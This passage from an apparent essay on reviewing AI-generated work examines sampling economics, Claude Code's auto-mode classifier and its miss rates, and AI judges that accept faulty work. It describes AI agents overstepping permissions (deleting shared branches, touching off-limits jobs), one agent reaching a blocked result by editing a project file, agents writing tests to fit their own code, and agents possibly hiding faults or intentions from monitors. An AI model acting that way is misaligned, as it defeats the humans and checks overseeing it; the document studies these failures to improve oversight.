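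Reviewers' knowledge also seems to matter for software quality. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* examined six releases of Qt and OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. Modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. McIntosh found a similar link between reviewers' expertise and quality in *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*.

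When reviewers lack time, they need more reviewing hours, later deadlines or less code. A better explanation would do little for an expert who has 2,000 lines to approve by evening. A newcomer who cannot follow the login code lacks knowledge, so an extra hour would help little. The team needs a different reviewer, a better explanation of why the author made the change, or time for the newcomer to learn the system. A team could find out which problem it has by letting reviewers take as long as they like over a few changes, then asking them to explain what each one does. Bodkin and colleagues propose formal audits of this kind.

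They also argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. This may be true of the expert who knows the work best, but most reviewers know it less well. A colleague who happens to be free may not understand a change that the person who built the login service finds simple.

Reviewers who lack time to read code carefully can eventually come to know too little about it. Programmers learn code they did not write partly by reviewing it, and they learn less when they skim. They also used to learn code by writing it, but AI agents now do much of the writing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote,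 "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Adams and colleagues considered this problem at Meta and concluded that RADAR has so far caused little loss of shared knowledge, because the changes it handles differ from the ones people usually review. They noted that the loss could grow as RADAR takes on more changes.

### When a quick approval is a good one

Some quick, silent approvals are sound. The reviewer may have agreed on the design with the author the day before, or may know the file so well that a glance is enough. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers talked to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time, and the review tool would not have recorded those conversations. Good tests may also have covered most of what the reviewer would otherwise need to check.

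Reviewers can also find nothing because the author has already caught the defects. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found almost no defects in these. The analysts read a sample of 300 such reviews and found that reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code, which suggests the notes hadn't lulled them into agreement. The analysts concluded that the authors had noticed their own mistakes while explaining the work.

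So a manager cannot tell from one ten-second approval that the reviewer was careless. But McIntosh and colleagues found that components with more silent approvals had more defects, which we would not expect if those approvals usually followed a good conversation elsewhere. Their evidence comes from projects whose developers worked in different countries, so it may not apply to a team that shares an office.

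Earlier discussion is also a weaker reason to approve quickly when an AI agent wrote the code. The developer who instructed the agent may have discussed the design with it at length, but the reviewer did not take part. Tests are a good reason to approve quickly if someone other than the agent wrote them from the original requirements, but a poor one if the agent wrote them to match its own code, as it did in the login case.

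A team can check whether its quick approvals happen mostly on busy days. If approvals are quick because the code is familiar and well tested, they should be quick on quiet days too. If reviewers approve similar changes much faster whenever the queue is long, they are probably running out of time.

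## The case for leaving most work unchecked

A team with more work than it can read has to leave some of it unchecked. The argument for unchecked approval applies even to a team with hours to spare, because many checks would catch too little to justify the time they take. On this view, some of what looks like fading attention or loafing is good judgement about which checks to skip.

### What a check is worth

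Suppose an item has a probability p of containing a fault, a check has a probability q of catching that fault, and catching it avoids a loss of L. On average the check is worth p × q × L, and it pays if that exceeds its cost, c:

p × q × L > c

Take a loss of $10,000, a check that catches half of all faults, and a cost of $20 in the reviewer's time:

| Chance of a fault | Value of the check | Value minus cost |
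|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 | $30 |
| 0.4% | $20 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $5 | −$15 |

Checking breaks even when one item in 250 is faulty. If an AI system improves from one fault in 100 items to one in 1,000, a reviewer who used to check everything and now checks almost nothing may have been right both times.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied the same reasoning to factories, assuming that a check catches every fault. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set that contained a bad one, so testing would save money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company lost nearly $18 a set by testing all 60 circuits in each one. A department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000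 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store saved money by checking them all.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which make a check less valuable, and anything the reviewer learns from reading, which makes it more valuable. A check is also harder to justify when time is short, because time spent reviewing spelling corrections is taken from reviewing the login service.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act on stored information, proves that verification has no value if the decision would be the same whatever the result. For example, a release manager whose objections never delay a release prevents no losses by reading carefully. Checking is also pointless before an action so dangerous that a sensible person would refuse it even if the check found no problems.

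### When the reviewer bears only part of the loss

A missed fault may cost the organisation $10,000, while the reviewer only has to sit through an awkward meeting. Suppose the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss but the whole cost of checking, which is $20 of effort per item. If one item in 100 is faulty and a check catches half the faults, checking an item is worth $50 to the organisation but only $5 to the reviewer. The organisation breaks even on checking when 0.4% of items are faulty, and the reviewer breaks even at 4%. Between those rates, the organisation wants a check that the reviewer has good reason to skip.

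*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, with or without checking the result. In the paper's main numerical example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. Workers who are slow at the task and poor at spotting the AI's mistakes still do best for themselves by using the AI and checking nothing, because the effort they save outweighs their share of the extra failures, but their employer ends up worse off. A slightly better AI can make such a worker switch from doing the whole task by hand to not checking at all. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy rely on it too much even by their own standards.

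Unchecked mistakes can also harm strangers. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who rely on a summary of many papers, some of them written by the same AI. If careful papers are right 80% of the time, most papers still give the right answer when the AI is wrong, as long as AI-written papers make up less than 37.5% of the total. Above that share, the AI's mistake becomes the majority view, and everyone who trusts the summary repeats it, even though each of them may have had good reason to skip the work of checking.

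These calculations are about imaginary people, but real people also respond to how hard a check is and what they gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze-solving studies with a total of 731 people and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy paid better and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. A fixed bias towards machines would not change with pay or ease of checking. The studies do not establish that participants checked the right amount.

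A researcher can't call someone complacent without knowing how much monitoring was appropriate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation. People using constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

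### Plans and permissions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for approval before it starts work. In its manual mode, it also asks permission for individual actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. That gap would not appear if users approved everything out of habit, so they seem to be rationing their attention.

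The formula suggests why they would. The agent has to guess what the user wants, so its plan has a fair chance of being wrong. A wrong plan can waste an hour of work, and the user is best placed to notice the mistake. A single command is usually harmless and often harder to judge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour. People made about 70% of decisions about what to do and 20% of decisions about how to do it.

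Experienced users also approve less in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupt the agent rises with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Many experienced users have apparently stopped approving each step and now intervene when something looks wrong.

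These figures do not measure the quality of either kind of review, because approval and rejection rates do not show whether people refused the right items. The 39% is not a detection rate, since people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another design. Anthropic accepts that most permission requests are probably for safe commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. When it planted a dangerous command among the requests, most testers approved it.

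Users' settings are also hard to explain as careful rationing of attention. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Someone who rationed attention by risk would exempt harmless commands and keep the prompt for destructive ones.

### How auditors and inspectors choose a sample

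A team can use risk-based sampling, in which reviewers examine all of the most dangerous items and a sample of the rest.

An AI system's confidence is one guide to risk. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment in which people judged statements with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, participants put in less effort and were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and send the uncertain ones to people. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate that the best policy would send far fewer cases to people and barely beat full automation. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a similar rule mathematically, in which a light check settles the clear cases and a more demanding one handles only the uncertain ones. Under either policy, nobody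 examines the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

Auditors avoid that gap by giving every item some chance of selection. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audit sampling, accepts that examining everything is seldom worth the cost. Auditors examine every item for which they will accept no sampling risk, such as any entry large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and sample the rest. They need a larger sample if they can tolerate less error, expect more of it, or have less evidence from other tests.

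The number of items a team must read to estimate its fault rate hardly depends on the total number of items, unless that total is very small. A team whose AI output grows tenfold can therefore estimate the rate without reading ten times as much. But sampling does not remove the faults in the unread items.

The standard gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a company breaking one of its own rules in up to 5% of cases. If 60 sampled cases all comply, the auditor may accept the result, because a true rate of 5% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Two or more breaches in the sample may be too many.

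Auditors may even skip detailed testing if other safeguards are strong enough. If a company's controls would miss 10% of serious errors and the auditor's other tests would miss 30% of those, only 3% would get through, which is below the 5% that the standard uses as an illustration. This calculation works only if the 30% is the miss rate for errors that got past the controls. In the login case, the human reviewer skipped the file because the AI reviewer had reported nothing, so the second safeguard was weakest on the errors that the first had missed.

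Factory inspectors adjust their samples as results come in. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes tables that grew out of American military inspection in the Second World War. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 parts and an acceptable fault rate of 1.5%, an inspector normally examines 125 parts and accepts the batch if no more than five are faulty. After too many rejected batches, the limit drops to three. After a run of good batches, the inspector may examine only 50 parts. A supplier whose work gets worse therefore faces a stricter test, and has to take back the batches that fail it. A software team could adjust its checking of each AI system and type of task in the same way, though code that customers already use is harder to withdraw.

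### Unknown, rare and deliberate faults

A team that stops checking also stops learning how often the work is faulty. It may keep using last year's fault rate after the developer has replaced the model or users have begun giving the AI harder tasks. Deming's rule assumes a stable process, and SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the process has not changed. So the team should keep carefully checking a small random sample, and check more after any change to the model, its instructions or its tasks. The team can also place known faults in the queue to help estimate how many its reviewers miss.

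Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If 5% of items are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are faulty, the chance is about 6%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an American audit guide, lists how high the true rate could plausibly be after a sample with no faults:

| Items sampled, all clean | Upper limit on the true rate |
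|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

None of these samples could confirm that the fault rate in the earlier example is below the break-even rate of 0.4%. That would take about 750 checks that find no faults, at a cost of $15,000. Both figures double if each check catches only half the faults. A team that handles 100,000 such items a year might find this worth paying, since checking them all would cost $2 million. For low-stakes work, a rough estimate is enough. If a fault costs $100 instead of $10,000, the same check is worth its cost only if more than 40% of items are faulty, and a small sample can rule that out.

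Some losses are too large to judge by their average cost. Suppose one command in 100,000 would destroy records worth $100 million. A $20 check that catches half of such commands saves an average of $500 per command, so under the formula every command is worth checking. But a team that has never suffered such a loss may leave it out of the calculation, and an organisation that the loss would bankrupt cannot recover it through savings on later items. The answer is to take these items out of the sample and check them all, as auditors do. Anthropic, which promotes automated approval, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Backups and staged releases also help by making the loss smaller. But it is hard to recognise the dangerous items in advance. The company in the login case had exempted configuration files from AI review, presumably because they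 seemed routine.

The formula also treats the chance of a fault as fixed, but people who want to get something past a reviewer will put it where nobody looks. AI agents trained to get their work approved might learn to do the same. Unpredictable sampling leaves no category of work completely safe for hiding faults, though it is much better at catching repeated cheating than a single act. If reviewers sample 5% of items and catch half the faults they see, one hidden fault has a 2.5% chance of being found, while 40 hidden faults have a 64% chance that at least one is found. A heavy penalty can make even a 2.5% chance deter a person, but it is less clear what would deter an AI agent. Once reviewers find a deliberate fault, they can no longer rely on the average fault rate. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to consider wider implications after discovering fraud than after an honest error.

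### Telling reliance from neglect

A reviewer who skips checks for good reasons can leave the same approval record as one who has stopped caring, but the two should behave differently when the stakes change. Unlike a neglectful reviewer, one who is rationing attention looks harder at a change to the login service than at a spelling correction, and checks more after a new model arrives or someone finds a fault. It would help to know whether Claude Code users refuse destructive commands more often than harmless ones, because the comparison between plans and permissions mixes two kinds of decision.

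Reviewers who adjust their checking to the risk can still misjudge that risk, so someone needs to re-examine a random sample of the unchecked approvals, work out what the missed faults cost the whole organisation, and compare that with the cost of the checks that would have caught them. If the checks would have cost more, relying on the unchecked work was justified, even though some faults got through.

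It also matters whether the team chose to leave work unchecked. A team that decides to let low-risk items through unread can announce this in advance, say what would make it start checking again, and mark those items "not reviewed". If it marks them "approved" like everything else, a release manager may rely on a check that nobody did.

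## The case for giving routine approval to AI

A team that cannot read all of its AI's work can have another AI read it, instead of letting some of it through unread. Supporters argue that people often give routine approvals out of habit, so little is lost by handing those approvals to a machine. An AI reviewer does not get tired and can read every request, which leaves people free to examine the few decisions that need them. On this view, the AI only has to do better than the person who would otherwise have clicked "approve", even if it is worse than a careful expert.

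Giving routine approval to AI is attractive because there is so much AI work to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Coding agents provide the best evidence, because some companies have already switched to automated approval for them. In August 2026 Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the default on every plan.

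### Why people stop reading permission requests

A developer who uses Claude Code in manual mode may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests in March 2026 and 97% by August. These rates are consistent with approval fatigue but do not prove it.

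*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than other developers. The survey cannot explain why, but people who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

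Some requests are also hard to judge however closely a person reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. A request to run "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the file could contain any code. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

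A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Even a mediocre AI reviewer would be an improvement for those users, because nobody is reviewing the actions now.

### How auto mode approves an action

Auto mode sends only some actions to an AI reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In the design that Anthropic described in March, an action goes through up to four steps:

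1. An allowlist lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also lets through commands that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. Programmers can inspect and undo them later in version control, the software that records changes to code.
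3. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage answers "block" or "allow" without any written reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs.
4. If the first stage answers "block", a second stage reads the same material and reasons through it before making the final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

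Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch agents that overreach while trying to help. In one incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" therefore does not authorise the agent to delete the shared copies.

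### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot affect the classifier's decision. An agent that is about to overstep can often produce a plausible justification, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. Removing the explanations makes this check more independent than the human review in the login case, where the reviewer saw the agent's description of the change.

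Anthropic also keeps the classifier from seeing the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page the agent has opened. An attacker can hide instructions in a page to hijack the agent, and the classifier might follow them too if it read the page.

Anthropic's classifier also did well in testing when it saw the user's messages but not the explanations and results. It performed worse on overreaching actions when Anthropic included them. When Anthropic removed all three, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

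However, the classifier sometimes lacks the facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Claude Code now gives the classifier a few facts, including whether a command would discard work the user has not saved to version control.

OpenAI gives the AI reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, more evidence than Anthropic gives its classifier, but also more of the agent's own account of what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions, and can look up missing information, but it does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The companies' published error rates do not show which design works better, because the companies tested their reviewers on different actions.

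### Missed actions and false alarms

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 benign actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because an agent that stops constantly would bring back the interruptions that made people turn off the checks.

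The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may also find that kind harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the losses from each change outweighed the gains.

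Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. So whether it makes most users safer depends on how carefully they check, and Anthropic went on to test this.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

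The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Even this small gain assumes that people would check as carefully with the classifier in place as they did without it. These results don't show whether two AI reviewers would miss the same commands.

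Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's detection rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so tiredness during the session cannot explain most of the misses. Many testers may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or may not have understood the command.

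Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If people who approve quickly also get through more requests, the late group would contain more of them, and its detection rate would be lower even if nobody had grown tired.

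Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and a modest difference in care would not close the gap. If people working on their own code were five times as good at spotting the commands, they would still stop only 68% of them.

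A more serious limit is that Anthropic did not compare the classifier with experts who had time to examine each command, because it wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The result is strong evidence for replacing habitual approval, but it offers little evidence on whether the classifier could replace an experienced engineer checking a change to a live database.

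The experiment also measured only detection. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate in March makes it unlikely that this classifier scored well by blocking too much, though that rate came from different actions.

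Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But Willison pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Outside firms hired by Anthropic have also tested auto mode by attacking it, and it stopped most of the attacks.

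### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

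These are percentages of flagged sessions only, so they do not show how often each mode leads to harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 356 harmless ones in manual mode and 976 in auto mode, the rates would be 24 out of 380 (6.3%) for manual mode and 24 out of 1,000 (2.4%) for auto mode. These rates would match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

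The safety systems may not have flagged the two modes so differently, but Anthropic does not report the numbers needed to rule out that difference. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for more dangerous work. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, with more chances for something to go wrong, in which case the figures would understate auto mode's advantage.

Some of the harm in manual-approval sessions may have come from commands that no person or classifier reviewed, because many users had written rules that let commands run without asking. That would still count against manual mode as people use it, but it would not show that the classifier was better than users at spotting harmful commands.

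### An independent test with unclear requests

Auto mode did much worse in the first independent evaluation, which used harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that could be misunderstood. In one, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar-looking jobs had to stay. The researchers decided beforehand which items the agent was allowed to touch.

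The agent took or attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of these unauthorised actions (81%). Of those 115, 51 never went to the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it received (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%).

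Auto mode let the agent edit files in the project folder without review, which left a gap in the protection. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a job that was off limits, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job from a list stored in that folder. Ji and colleagues do not think the agent was trying to evade the classifier. It edited the files because the usual command was not available.

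Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They designed the requests so that permitted and forbidden items looked alike, used simulated systems that sometimes lacked the normal commands, and tested one model on the April version of auto mode. The rate for everyday work is probably much lower. Still, the results show that a classifier can do well on obviously dangerous commands but badly when the danger depends on who owns a particular file or job.

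Project edits still mostly skip the classifier, apart from edits to certain protected files. The agent's one-line change in the login case was a project edit, so auto mode would probably have allowed it without review. By default, auto mode stops an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but a human had approved the login change. How safe it is to let edits through therefore depends on the code review that follows.

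An AI reviewer has better evidence when it can see what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated environment. An AI reviewer then compares the effects with the user's task, and the system undoes the command if the reviewer rejects it. In tests against six existing systems, it had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes on both sets of tasks. Such a system would help with a command like "setup.py", whose name reveals almost nothing about its effects.

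### The requests that still reach a person

When AI handles routine approvals, people see very few requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, the user would have received the other 720 as requests. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

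OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in a test with artificial cases. That is close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but the cases were different, and OpenAI had no human comparison group. The reviewer also never sees harmful actions that the agent can take inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it would not protect against a model that was hiding its intentions, which could make its requests look harmless.

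When a classifier approves routine actions, a larger share of the actions left for people to review is dangerous. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and the classifier has the error rates that Anthropic reported in March. It would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If a person then reviewed all 57, about 30% would be dangerous, compared with 0.2% before. People find more targets when targets are common, so they should check these actions better. But about three dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them first. To find those three, a person would have to check more than 3,000 approved actions for each one.

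When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else first, and auto mode starts asking the user only after repeated blocks. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks "usually mean the classifier is missing context" about the user's systems. Users may therefore learn that the requests they see are mostly false alarms, and go back to approving them by habit. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which each request makes the user more likely to approve the next. In that simulation, asking less often helped only if the remaining requests were about the actions that mattered.

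Anthropic makes it harder to approve a dangerous action by accident. If a user tells the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history), the classifier still blocks the action until the user names the branch. Typing the name takes more thought than clicking a button, though the user could still copy it without considering the consequences.

Some users approve certain actions themselves and leave the rest to AI. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of how three customers use the product, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for ordinary work but verifies each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic, which sells the product, chose these success stories, but they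 show the division of labour that supporters of AI approval have in mind.

### Whether people examine the decisions they keep

People are also supposed to keep the larger decisions, such as what the agent should do and how to interpret its results. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that they do give these decisions some thought. But when an AI agent does the work leading up to a decision, it can influence what the person decides.

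In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code to study data and recommend a policy. Before choosing what to recommend, the analysts had to make four choices about the analysis, each between two defensible options. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and it made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know this.

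Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time in the four decisions about the analysis, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in this study were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The analysts may have thought about the arguments and found them convincing. But a coin flip had decided which arguments they heard, so their agreement was poor evidence that another expert would have made the same choice. They had only a few decisions to make, so asking people for fewer approvals may not be enough to make their judgement independent of the agent's.

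## Whether AI reviewers reject bad work and fail independently

An AI reviewer can read every item with the same attention and still miss most of the faults. A person who misses a fault late in the afternoon because they are tired might have caught it that morning, but a model that cannot recognise a certain kind of fault will miss it every time. Claude Code's classifier caught dangerous commands at a steady rate however long the session lasted, but a steady rate is not necessarily a high one, since a reviewer could consistently catch 89% of faults or only 20%.

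The case for letting an AI reviewer approve work depends on the share of sound items it accepts and the share of faulty items it catches. A single accuracy figure combines the two, and when most work is sound, it mainly reflects the first. It also matters whether the reviewer misses the same faults as whoever did or checked the work before it.

### Judges that accept almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how often language models accept valid feedback and, separately, how often they reject invalid feedback. Six models wrote comments telling high-school students what was wrong with 366 faulty Python programs the students had written. Human experts marked each comment as valid or invalid, and fourteen models then judged the comments. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern the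 researchers call agreeableness bias.

The experts' counts add up to 5,973 comments, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything unread (92%). About 6% of the comments the first judge approved would still be invalid, compared with 7.6% of all comments, so a student would learn very little from its approval.

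Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but it also rejected 16% of the valid ones. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, though the researchers needed the experts' labels to determine that four was the best threshold.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that a model checking a proof with a gap sometimes supplies the missing argument itself and passes the proof without mentioning the gap. Specific instructions helped some models. With 12 sets of instructions, each directing attention to something different, one small model found 137 of 140 errors, but another found only 90. The researchers had tuned the instructions on a larger model from the first model's family, so a checklist that works for one AI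 reviewer may not suit another.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with medical images. Six models checked their own answers to questions about the images and, on average, accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Both this study and the student-program study show that a fluent reviewer can approve most of the faulty work it checks. Neither gives the detection rate of a current leading model, because the models in the image study were small, freely available and much weaker than the best commercial systems, and the judges in the student-program study all date from 2025 or earlier.

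### Reviewers that do reject

AI reviewers are much better at catching faults that have a definite form. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on diagrams that show which claims in a text support which others. The test used 112 correct diagrams and copies that had been damaged, for example by deleting a required field or making claims support each other in a circle.

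| Reviewer | Sound work accepted | Faulty work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Typical judge (Jain and colleagues) | over 96% | under 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Four objections out of 14 (Jain and colleagues) | 95.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Bąba and Chudziak) | 90.2% | 93% to 100%, depending on the fault |

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a newer model, so the kind of fault may not explain the whole difference. But a broken link in a diagram is easy to point to, whereas judging a comment on a student's loop requires working out what the loop does. The easy faults also didn't need an AI reviewer, since an ordinary program found every one in about a millisecond without rejecting any correct diagrams. The AI reviewer took almost three seconds and changed its verdict on 6% of the correct diagrams when the researchers asked again.

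The best evidence that AI reviewers find faults people miss comes from working software. In Anthropic's retrospective analysis, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that earlier checks missed and that caused incidents on claude.ai. OpenAI's reviewer did better with access to tools, perhaps because running a program produces evidence that does not depend on the reviewer's judgement.

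These results show that AI review is not always an empty approval. They do not establish a general detection rate, because Anthropic's analysis started with faults that had already caused trouble.

### A verifier that rejected every proof

A broken reviewer can also reject everything. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system of AI agents to work on an open problem. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find how large a share the adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians had narrowed the answer to between 3/5 and 2/3.

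The researchers had no proof-checking software for this problem, so they had three AI verifiers (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) examine each claimed proof. The system accepted a proof only if all three approved. If a verifier crashed or returned something the software could not read, the software recorded "not approved" so that no unchecked proof could get through.

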